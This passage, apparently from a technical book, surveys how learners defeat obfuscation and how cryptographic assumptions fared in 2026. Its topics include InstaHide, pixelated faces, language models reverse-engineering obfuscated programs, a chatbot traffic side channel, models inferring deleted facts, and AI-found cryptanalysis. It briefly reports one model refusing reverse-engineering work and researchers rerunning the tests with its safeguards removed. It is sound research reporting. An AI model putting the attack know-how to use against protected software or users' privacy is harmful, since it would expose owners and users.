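The weights λ are random and add up to 1. The mask s then gives every pixel value a random sign, so 0.3 and −0.3 are equally likely. InstaHide blends the labels of the two private images with the same weights and publishes the blended labels too. The designers argued that breaking the scheme would take about |P|^k steps, where |P| is the number of public images and k is the number of images in each blend. For a million public images and k = 6, that is about 10^36 steps.

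They also published a challenge of 5,000 images made from 100 private ones. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered near-copies of all 100 in under an hour.

Their attack first takes the absolute value of every pixel, which makes the random signs irrelevant. A neural network trained on other images then predicts whether two published images share a private one. It was 91 per cent accurate in tests. That alone would not be enough, because only about 4 per cent of the pairs in the challenge share a private image. If the network's error rate is the same for pairs that share an image and pairs that don't, about 70 per cent of the pairs it flags are false positives. But each private image went into about 100 published ones, so the attackers could look for groups in which nearly every pair scored highly. A second network, which compared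 each image with four members of a group at once, was 96 per cent accurate.

The last step is to solve for the private pixels. The blended labels reveal the weights of the two private images, so each published pixel gives an equation in the private pixels, with the public images acting as noise. Combining 100 such equations reduces the noise roughly tenfold. The lost signs make the equations nonlinear, so the attackers solved them by gradient descent.

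The attack never identifies any public image, so the figure of 10^36 does not apply to it. That figure, like the 26! keys of a substitution cipher, measures the work of one particular method. Blending in more public images helps the attacker, because their sum then behaves more like the random noise that averaging removes.

An owner could publish each private image only once, so that an attacker has no blends of the same image to group. Carlini and colleagues tested this defence on blends of one private image with three public ones, assuming the attacker has the whole public collection. In most cases, a network trained on similar pictures could restore most of the missing pixel signs, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. The researchers then searched the collection for the public images that best matched the blend and subtracted them. They found all three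 in 69 per cent of cases.

Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* that the original attack can be defeated simply by randomly altering the private images before blending them. They then broke the repaired scheme, using one network to group the blended images and another to merge each group into a clean picture.

Huang and colleagues replied that the challenge tested InstaHide where it is most vulnerable. In federated learning, where participants share only model updates computed from their data, an attacker would first have to reconstruct the obfuscated images from those updates. They also pointed out that the attack's running time grows quickly with the number of private images. For 50,000 private images published 50 times each, comparing every pair of published images at the speed achieved in the challenge would take nearly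 five years. The comparisons can run on many machines at once, however, so this would be a modest obstacle.

Any scheme of this type leaks some information. If disguised images are useful for training, an attacker can use them to train 100 models, each answering a different yes-or-no question about the original image. Suppose the questions are independent, the answer to each is "yes" for half of all images, and each model is right 75 per cent of the time. The models' answers will then match the true answers for the original image about 75 times, and those for an unrelated image only about 50 times. An attacker who has both images can therefore tell which one the owner disguised. Carlini and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Homomorphic encryption avoids the problem because training on encrypted data produces an encrypted model, which is useless without the key.

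### Blurred and pixelated faces

Pixelation divides part of a picture into squares and replaces each square with its average colour. Newspapers and broadcasters have long used it to hide faces. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) tested pixelation, YouTube's face blurring, and P3, a system that encrypts the largest of the numbers that describe a JPEG image and leaves the rest public.

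Their attack needed no insight into any of these methods. They took labelled pictures, applied the same disguise to them, and trained an ordinary image-recognition network on the results. For the blurred faces, they used YouTube's own tool. They then tested the networks on different pictures of the same people or of the same kinds of object:

| Pictures | Disguise | Accuracy | Accuracy of random guessing |
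|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 40 people | YouTube's blur | 57% | 2.5% |
| Faces of 40 people | Squares up to 16 pixels wide | over 95% | 2.5% |
| Faces of 40 people | P3 | 97% | 2.5% |
| Faces of 530 celebrities | Squares 16 pixels wide | 57% | 0.19% |
| Faces of 530 celebrities | P3 | 40% | 0.19% |
| Ten kinds of vehicle and animal | Squares 8 pixels wide | 50% | 10% |

Pixelation deletes information. The pictures of the 40 people measured 92 by 112 pixels, so squares 16 pixels wide reduce about 10,300 grey values to 42, too few to reconstruct every detail of the original. But 42 values of eight bits each can hold 336 bits, and picking out one of 40 people takes only 5.3. Even if most of the 336 bits describe the lighting or the pose, more than enough are left to identify the person.

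The attack chooses from a list of known people, so it can't name a stranger. For the 40 faces, the network had trained on eight other pictures of each person. McPherson and colleagues consider such a list realistic for the operator of a social network, who already has pictures of most users.

P3's designers had checked that standard face-recognition software failed on the public part of their images. But that software had learned from unobfuscated faces, so the test showed little about how well software trained on the public parts would do.

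### Language models and obfuscated programs

Companies usually sell software as machine code, without the more readable source code. Working out what such a program does is called reverse engineering. To make this harder, vendors use obfuscation tools that have no security proof, because provably secure obfuscation is still far too slow to use.

The tools combine several tricks. One replaces simple arithmetic with equivalent but confusing formulas, so that x + y becomes (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y). For 5 and 3, this gives 6 + 2 = 8. *Control-flow flattening* cuts the program into pieces and uses a central loop to select which piece runs next. Other tools add branches that never run. *Virtualization*, one of the strongest methods, translates the program into an invented instruction set and supplies an interpreter for it.

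Early tests of language models on obfuscated code gave mixed results. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) tested them on 36,260 obfuscated programs in JavaScript, which websites distribute as text, and found that their output was closer to the original code than that of earlier tools. Machine code was harder to recover, and *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) cites a finding that flattening and false branches each cut the success rate of decompilation, which turns machine code back into source code, by over 70 per cent.

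*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on programs obfuscated with up to six techniques at once. With all six, DeepSeek-R1's output scored 63 per cent on an automatic measure of how similar its meaning was to the original program's. However, code obfuscated only with false branches already scored 71 per cent before any model processed it, and DeepSeek-R1's version scored 69. The model did cut the estimated effort of reading the code by 63 per cent, so it made the code easier to read but no more faithful to the original.

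Asking a model to recover a specific secret is a clearer test. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* hid an eight-character password in a small program, obfuscated the program with different combinations of techniques from the Tigress obfuscator, and gave the results to Claude Opus 4.6, which could read the program but not run it. The model recovered the password from 8 of the 20 versions that the researchers could evaluate, at an average cost of $2.39. It failed on all seven versions with the heaviest combinations, at an average cost of $4.32. The researchers then retested six of the combinations that the model had beaten, using each technique's most aggressive settings. The model still recovered the password from all six, although one cost 4.5 times as much to break as before.

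Elastic Security Labs also had the model help design defences against itself. One defence wraps the program in 100,000 layers of encryption, each of which contains part of the key to the next. The model worked out how the layers fit together, but ran out of budget trying to decrypt them with slow code it had written. The defence only works against someone who can't run the program, because a single run strips off all the layers and leaves the inner program in memory.

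*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test in which the models could use debuggers and emulators. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, averaging 16,900 lines each, and 44 protections that draw on ideas from commercial obfuscators. The models could not have seen any of this code in training. Each of the 262 versions of the programs came with six tasks, such as decoding a secret file format or undoing the effects of simulated malware.

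To measure the effect of the protections, the researchers compared protected and unprotected versions of the same programs, compiled in the same way:

| Model | Average tasks solved without protection, out of 6 | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given exactly | 0.10 lower than without |

Protection mainly raised GPT-6 Astra's cost per solved task, by a factor of 1.5. Overall, the model averaged $13.50 and 18 minutes per program. These averages leave out 81 of the 262 versions, largely because the model refused the work on safety grounds. With safeguards and budget limits removed, it completed all six tasks in 88 per cent of attempts, and at least one of four attempts succeeded on 99 per cent of the versions. The researchers used a grading program to identify the successful attempts. An attacker would have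 to identify them without a grader, but could check some answers, such as a password, by running the program itself.

These results show that the same protection can stop one model almost completely and barely slow down another. Anyone who had tested the 44 protections only on Claude Fable 5.1 would have greatly overestimated how well they work. The results don't show how much models improved between April and August, because Elastic Security Labs did not let its model run the program and the protections were different.

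Familiarity with the code also affects how much a learner recovers. Spence and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol an unprotected compression program that differed from a public one by about 200 lines, and the model solved every version for about $2 each. A new program of realistic size for the same task cost about $31 per version to attempt, and the model did not fully solve all of them. If someone obfuscates well-known code, the learner may therefore already have learned most of it.

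There is less evidence on specific commercial products. *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that a conventional program beat other publicly available automated tools on code protected by VMProtect, a widely used virtualizer. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) describes a small language model that labels the components of virtualized code with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Finding the interpreter this way is a useful start, but it doesn't reveal what the hidden program does.

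Decompilation results are also hard to generalize. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that most tests of language-model decompilers use a few narrow benchmarks. The survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) finds that studies differ too much in their models and methods to show whether the improvements carry over.

Early in 2026, a customer of the security firm Quarkslab declared that language models had made obfuscation obsolete, after one of them recovered hidden strings from the customer's protected library. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

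### Encrypted conversations with chatbots

Encrypted traffic can reveal what people are talking about even when the encryption isn't broken. Most chatbots send their replies a few characters at a time. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the characters but not how many there are, because each encrypted message is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Suppose a reply begins with the pieces "Money", " laundering", " is" and " illegal", and encryption adds 100 bytes to each. An eavesdropper sees packets of 105, 111, 103 and 108 bytes, and when each was sent.

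McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether these sizes and times reveal the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 chatbots about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, 100 times each, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained standard classifiers on the traffic and tested them on phrasings held back from training. On a scale where 100 per cent is perfect and random guessing gets about 50, the best classifier scored over 98 per cent for 12 chatbots. The lowest score was 71 per cent, for one of Amazon's models. For most of the chatbots, packet sizes alone were nearly as revealing as sizes and times together.

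A government looking for a rare topic would need far more precision than this. McDonald and Bar Or project that, with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering, an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations on 17 of the chatbots without any false alarms. The experiment was too small to establish that. If the eavesdropper caught 20 per cent of the targets, one false alarm in every 50,000 other conversations would make half of all alarms false. The experiment used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to rule out such a rate. The study also covered only one topic.

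Simple defences helped only a little. Adding random amounts of padding reduced the attack's score against one chatbot from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. For another, sending five pieces at a time reduced it from 98.2 to 94.8, and inserting fake packets reduced it from 98.1 to 93.3. Fake packets also typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending packets of identical size at a constant rate would offer much stronger protection, but it wastes bandwidth and slows replies.

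OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their main results. Some other providers declined to act. The attack did not break the cipher, and a new cipher that preserved message lengths would leak in the same way.

### Facts that training data never state

Deleting information seems safer than any way of disguising it, because a learner can't extract information that isn't in the data, but complete deletion is difficult. An AI developer might remove every statement of a dangerous fact from a model's training data and still leave enough scattered hints to infer it.

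In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can put such hints together. They trained GPT-3.5 on noisy distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", which was Paris. No example named Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. After training on about 5,000 examples for each of five such places, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time, without being shown the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

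In another task, the model saw only sums modulo 2 of several hidden bits, which makes the task a small version of learning parities. It assigned an average probability of 80 per cent to the correct values of individual bits. It was much less reliable at identifying a mixture of two unnamed functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models.

Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of that time were unlikely to infer a really dangerous fact this way, because it would require more complicated reasoning. Their experiments also gave the model unusually many hints. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on a globe, and the model had thousands of noisy ones, in a data set made for the purpose. The researchers wrote data that never stated the fact, rather than deleting it from existing data. Real training data would contain fewer hints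 among far more irrelevant text, though its variety might help a model make the connection.

Later work suggests that the ability extends beyond these tasks. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can describe behaviour they learned only from examples. It also reports that models use facts from earlier training data to draw conclusions about new data.

To undo encryption, a learner needs the key or a weakness in the cipher. If a deletion leaves hints behind, the deleted fact is protected only by the difficulty of piecing them together. A developer can test a cipher by trying to break it, but checking a deletion requires knowing everything else that bears on the deleted fact.

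### Four causes of failure

The leaks in these schemes have four main causes, and each calls for a different repair:

| Scheme | Main cause | What the learner used | What would stop the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring and pixelation | No secret key | Training examples made with the same filter | A solid block of colour over the face |
| Code obfuscation | No secret key | A program that contains everything needed to run it | Keeping the secret part on the owner's server |
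| InstaHide | Preserved similarity | Resemblance between blends of the same image | Encryption that hides resemblance, at a high computing cost |
| Encrypted chatbot traffic | Side information | Packet sizes and times | Equal packets at a constant rate |
| P3 | Redundancy elsewhere in the data | Public numbers that correlate with the encrypted ones | Encrypting the whole image |
| Deletion from training data | Redundancy elsewhere in the data | Hints in other documents | Removing the hints too, if anyone can find them |

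Public-key encryption also lets an eavesdropper make unlimited training examples, but it keeps the decryption key private and uses fresh randomness to give the same message a different ciphertext each time. Pixelation has no secret key and no randomness, so an attacker with a list of suspects can pixelate a picture of each one and see which result is closest to the obfuscated image.

The causes can also occur together. InstaHide drew new random signs for every published image, which is good practice, but most of the signs could still be inferred from the redundancy of ordinary photographs. Its labels were side information that revealed the blending weights.

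None of these cases required a learner to solve a problem that anyone had good reason to think was hard. The results therefore don't indicate how learners would do against a sound cipher used properly. Attacks on the ciphers themselves are separate evidence.

These cases also don't show how often practical obfuscation fails. Researchers can publish when they break a scheme but usually have nothing to publish when they can't. Famous schemes and public challenges also attract the most attackers, so the published record contains a larger share of broken schemes than a random sample would. Studies that choose their targets in advance and report every result are less biased. Elastic Security Labs reported its 12 failures as well as its 8 successes, and McDonald and Bar Or listed the chatbots that leaked little as well as those that leaked almost everything. Secrecy biases the record in the other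 direction, because criminals and intelligence agencies that defeat a scheme have good reason to hide it.

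## How firm the cryptographic assumptions are after the attacks of 2026

Nobody has proved that factoring, LWE or inverting a good cipher is hard. Cryptographers believe they are hard mainly because skilled people have tried for years to solve them and failed. Such a record can end suddenly. The encryption scheme SIKE was based on a problem that had been public since 2011, and it was still a candidate for standardization in 2022. That year, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it with an attack that ran in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

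LWE has withstood some serious attempts to break it since Regev introduced it in 2005. Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, announced a quantum algorithm that would solve some versions of LWE in polynomial time, but withdrew the claim within days because of a flaw in one step. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes another attempt, from August 2026. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry soon proved that the algorithm discards information it would need, so no better analysis could make it work.

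### From the hardest lattice to a typical key

A theorem also supports LWE. One part of it, which is easy to show, is that anyone who can solve LWE for one secret in a thousand can solve it for every secret. Take the earlier equation modulo 17 with coefficients (4, 9), right-hand side 7 and secret (3, 5). The attacker picks random numbers, say (1, 2), and adds 4 × 1 + 9 × 2 = 22, or 5 modulo 17, to the right-hand side. This gives 12, which is a valid right-hand side for the secret (4, 7) with the same error as before. The attacker doesn't know either secret, but can find the old one by solving for the new one and subtracting (1, 2). Each try produces a new random secret, so a few thousand tries will almost certainly include one that the attacker's method can solve.

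Regev's theorem shows that a solver for random LWE equations can be used to find short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest. The method starts with very long vectors in the lattice, which are easy to find. Suppose we also have a point close to some point of a second lattice, called the dual. Multiplying the long vectors by this point gives LWE equations whose secret identifies the nearest point of the dual lattice and whose errors come from the small distance to it. An LWE solver can therefore find nearest points in the dual lattice. Regev's quantum procedure uses this ability to produce somewhat shorter vectors in the original lattice. Repeating the process shrinks them until they are within a fixed power of n of the shortest possible length. With the modulus n² and errors around √n, as in Vardi's proof, that factor is roughly n^2.5.

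Finding an approximately shortest vector may be much easier than finding the shortest. Dorit Aharonov and Regev showed in 2004 that approximation within a factor of about √n is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which few researchers expect. LWE could therefore be easy even if P ≠ NP.

Regev's theorem also requires errors on the order of √n, or about 23 when n is 512. ML-KEM, the encryption standard based on Kyber, uses errors between −3 and 3 at that size. The case for its security therefore rests on estimates of how much computation the best attacks would need, and the theorem supports it only indirectly.

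### Factoring and quantum computers

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers in polynomial time. His method finds the period of a repeating sequence. Modulo 33, the powers of 5 are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the list repeats. The period is 10, and the fifth power, halfway through, is 23. Its square is 1 modulo 33, so (23 − 1) × (23 + 1) is a multiple of 33. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 33 is 11, and that of 24 and 33 is 3, which gives both prime factors.

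Nobody knows how to find the period quickly for a 2,048-bit number on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the exponents at once and use interference to pick out the period. Existing quantum computers are far too small to do this for RSA, but with a large enough one, Eve could factor the public number, compute the private key, and recover the hidden function that Kearns and Valiant proved hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant's first results therefore apply only to learners without a quantum computer, as do Angluin and Kharitonov's results based on RSA and factoring.

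A quantum computer would break the assumptions behind Kearns and Valiant's proofs, but the classes they studied would still be hard to learn from random examples if LWE is hard for quantum computers. Klivans and Sherstov's hardness result for intersections of halfspaces covers both threshold circuits and formulas, because such an intersection is a two-layer threshold circuit and a polynomial-size formula can compute it. Finite automata are also hard to learn under this assumption, because an automaton can decrypt Regev's LWE-based scheme by keeping a running total modulo q as it reads the ciphertext.

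### HAWK, AES and eight smaller schemes

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks, published in July, that the model Claude Mythos Preview found. One targets HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. HAWK's public key describes a disguised lattice, an ordinary grid of whole-number points, and the private key undoes the disguise. Earlier work had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, and the model found one.

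The symmetry reduced the number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's program should take about three hours and 42 minutes to do this on a server with 96 processor cores. At the same speed per step, the old attack would have needed about 2.7 million core-years. The new attack still takes exponential time, so larger HAWK keys remain impractical to recover, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security. A researcher with no expertise in lattice cryptography supervised the discovery, which took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

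The other attack is on a version of AES-128, the most widely used cipher, reduced from ten rounds to seven. The best earlier attacks stored a large table of intermediate results and looked for matches with values computed from the ciphertexts. For each match, the attacker had to try all 256 values of one unknown quantity. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, which made the attack 200 to 800 times faster, even including the work of computing the fingerprint. The attacker still needs encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, about 4 × 10^31, and the attack doesn't work on all ten rounds.

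A preliminary result on the cipher LEA is a larger advance. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The result shows how much an attack on a less-studied cipher can improve in one step, though it doesn't threaten the full cipher either.

*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, August 2026) reports that AI agents found failures in eight published constructions. The agents proposed many possible attacks, nearly all of them wrong, and exact calculations filtered out the bad ones before a researcher reviewed the rest. One of the eight was a commitment scheme, which is supposed to let a sender fix a hidden message and reveal it later, but the flaw let the sender reveal any message at all. In two versions of an encryption scheme, an attacker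 could recover the message from a single ciphertext. A voting protocol let voters prove how they had voted, which exposes them to coercion.

Olejnik and Naskrecki found that every scheme that failed leaked secrets through a flaw in its construction, while the underlying problem was still hard. Some schemes used a public calculation that erased or exposed the relation they were meant to hide, in one case by multiplying by zero. Others used random values that did not have the distribution their designers claimed. The same mistakes can occur in an obfuscator built on a sound hard problem, or in a proof that a function is hard to learn. A faulty reduction would make such a proof invalid even if LWE is hard.

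### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition mentions at most three variables, as in "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. Known algorithms improve on this only by reducing the constant multiplying n in the exponent. The hypothesis is that no algorithm runs in time 2^o(n), meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

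OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis Is False*, a preprint dated 17 October 2026 and revised on 25 October. An internal OpenAI model found the proof. Anthropic published a separate proof by Claude on 26 October. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) explains that both results are stronger than a disproof requires, because the algorithms count all the satisfying assignments in time 2^o(n) for any fixed limit k on the number of variables per condition. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites another, more elementary disproof from November, by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

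The algorithms are useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's method stops being an exhaustive search. For the better of the method's two versions, the formula needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only around 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store such a formula.

The theoretical saving is also small. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, namely that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. They show how to recover, in a slightly weaker form, most lower bounds that relied on the old hypothesis. A running time of 2^(n^0.9) would refute the weaker hypothesis, but one of 2^(n/√log n) does not, because √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

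The proof soon led to attacks on encryption. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's direction, starts from a theorem about *tensor networks*. These represent a large count as many small tables linked by shared variables. A network with s links can be evaluated in time 2^O(s/√log s). With a million links, the √log s term divides the exponent by only about 4.5, even before allowing for the enormous constants.

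Smart's attack represents Ring-LWE, a structured version of LWE, as such a network. When the modulus is a power of two, the attacker can reduce every equation to a smaller power of two, which shrinks the network. In the main example, every entry of the secret is 0 or 1. Ring-LWE's structure keeps the network's size roughly proportional to n. For plain LWE, where the coefficients form an n by n table of unrelated numbers, a direct network would have about n² links, and evaluating it would take longer than trying all 2^n secrets with entries of 0 or 1.

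The attack also needs small errors. It takes subexponential time only if the logarithm of the number of possible errors grows more slowly than √log n. The errors in Vardi's proof are around √n, whose logarithm is half of log n, so they are far too large. Smart finds no practical size at which the attack would beat conventional attacks.

kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that at the end of October researchers in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve encryption and signatures rely on these logarithms being hard to compute.

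### How small errors weaken plain LWE

The theorems on halfspaces, juntas and decision trees use plain LWE, in which every equation has its own random coefficients. The difficulty of LWE depends heavily on the size of the errors. If every error is −1, 0 or 1, each error e satisfies e(e − 1)(e + 1) = 0. Since e is the right-hand side minus a weighted sum of the secret numbers, this is an exact cubic equation in the secret. With 512 secret numbers, there are about 22.6 million products of up to three of them. An attacker with somewhat more equations than that can treat each product as a new variable and use Gaussian elimination. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge introduced this method in 2011. It slows as the errors grow and takes subexponential time only if they are small enough.

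Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, needs far fewer equations, only slightly more than n. The running time is 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). This is technically subexponential, but ln ln n is 1.8 for n = 512 and only 2.6 for n = 1,000,000. The algorithm works for plain LWE in two settings:

| Modulus | Size of the errors |
|---|---|
| A fixed power of n | Smaller than every fixed power of n |
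| Larger than every fixed power of n | Up to a fixed power of n |

Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, extended the method with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Their algorithms cover versions, with growing parameters, of all seven lattice schemes that reached the third round of NIST's competition, including FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices. The algorithms don't require a quantum computer. Gao and colleagues point out that they have not shown any loss of security at the parameter sizes people use.

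Vardi's version of LWE lies outside both settings in the table, because its modulus and its errors are both fixed powers of n. The best attacks there still take exponential time. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, give their exponent as on the order of

n × log q × log n / (log q − log e)²,

where q is the modulus and e is the size of the errors. With q = n² and e = √n, the logarithms cancel and leave a constant multiple of n. The quantum approach that Bai and colleagues studied, which turns LWE into a problem about hidden shifts, is no faster for plain LWE.

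Regev's theorem also requires errors of about √n. When the modulus is a fixed power of n, the new attacks work only when the errors are much smaller, so they don't conflict with his guarantee about the hardest lattices.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an internal research version of Claude. One gives a quantum attack on *module lattices*, the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for encryption and signatures. Martin (2026) notes in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three contain results supporting the security of lattice cryptography.

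Structure makes keys shorter by using one list of numbers for several equations. Suppose the secret is (3, 5) modulo 17 and the list is (4, 9). The list gives a first equation with coefficients (4, −9), and swapping the numbers and dropping the minus sign gives a second with coefficients (9, 4). Without errors, their right-hand sides are −33 and 47, or 1 and 13 modulo 17. In general, a list of n numbers gives n equations. ML-KEM-512 uses four lists of 256 numbers in a two-by-two grid, so 1,024 numbers replace the 262,144 that an unstructured table would need. The length of each list is called the *degree*, and the number of lists side by side is the *rank*, which is 2 in ML-KEM-512.

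An attacker can try to exploit the resulting symmetry. Before November, the best practical attacks mostly treated structured lattices like any others. The new attack takes n^O(log n) time for degree n and any fixed rank. Leaving out constants, that is 2^64 for degree 256 and 2^81 for degree 512. In an ordinary exponential attack, doubling n would double the exponent.

The constants are large, however. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who saw the papers in advance, estimates that attacking ML-KEM-512 this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, which is vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare estimated that the attack needs at least billions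 of error-corrected qubits, while present machines have only thousands of qubits of any kind.

Larger versions of the standards also increase the rank rather than the degree, which makes the attack much slower. ML-KEM, for example, keeps the degree at 256 and increases the rank from 2 to 3 or 4. When the news first emerged, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He added in a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the slowdown from a higher rank. Homomorphic encryption is more exposed in this respect, because it usually has a rank of 1 and degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands. CIRG's estimate covers only the two standards.

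The results are more reassuring for unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no improved attack on them, with or without a quantum computer, and CIRG says other results in the papers strengthen their theoretical foundation. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for the security of schemes based on unstructured lattices. Because a failed search is stronger evidence when it is thorough, CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each.

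Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, and recommends using the highest security level each application allows and combining schemes based on different mathematical problems. If a scheme combines two keys properly, an attacker has to break both.

### What the US government has not disclosed

Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal agencies issued a statement about separate findings. The NSA said American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the same discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption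 Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports. The NSA also told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption.

The agencies did not name the companies or the affected algorithms, or say how much an attack would cost or whether it requires a quantum computer. Three days later, in a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers, which many people had assumed the agencies meant. The companies are keeping their methods secret and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027.

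*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several outsiders' attempts to work out the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, noticed that NSA guidance steers users away from 256-bit elliptic curves while still allowing larger curves and RSA for now. He inferred that ordinary computers may be able to attack the 256-bit curves faster than expected. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, one of these curves, was broken, though cryptographers often use that word for attacks that are still impractical. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who said the company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

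The security firm Bitsight treats the NSA's list as a checklist for inventorying old systems, and Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe any listed algorithm as broken. On 3 December, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys from March 2027. That fits Valsorda's inference, but Google could also be speeding up a change it had to make anyway.

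A break in elliptic curves or RSA would matter much less to learning theory than to banks and governments. The post-quantum standards that the companies say are unaffected include lattice schemes and a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. If the companies are right, LWE and at least one good candidate for a one-way function have survived both the published and the undisclosed attacks.

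### Which learning results are affected

| Learning result | Assumption | Effect of the 2026 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Some keyed functions are unlearnable | At least one one-way function exists | None |
| Formulas, threshold circuits and automata, by Kearns and Valiant's proof | RSA or factoring is hard | None published; the undisclosed findings may matter |
| Intersections of halfspaces | Plain LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, even on a quantum computer | None |
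| Juntas and decision trees, weaker bounds | Plain LWE has no algorithm in time 2^O(n^β) | None |
| Juntas and decision trees, strongest bound | Plain LWE has no algorithm in time 2^o(n) | None at the required error size, though smaller errors are no longer safe |
| DNF formulas | Local generators or random constraint problems are hard | Exponential hardness is ruled out, but the theorems don't need it |
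| Learning from too few examples takes exponential time | Some NP problems take exponential time | 3-SAT can no longer serve as the hard problem |

The most general barrier to learning is the hardest to remove, because it requires only that some one-way function exist. Any secure cipher or hash function would provide one, as would LWE if it is hard, so an attacker would have to break every candidate to make all keyed functions learnable. The attack on seven-round AES does not break the full cipher, and the failure of HAWK eliminates only one of many candidates.

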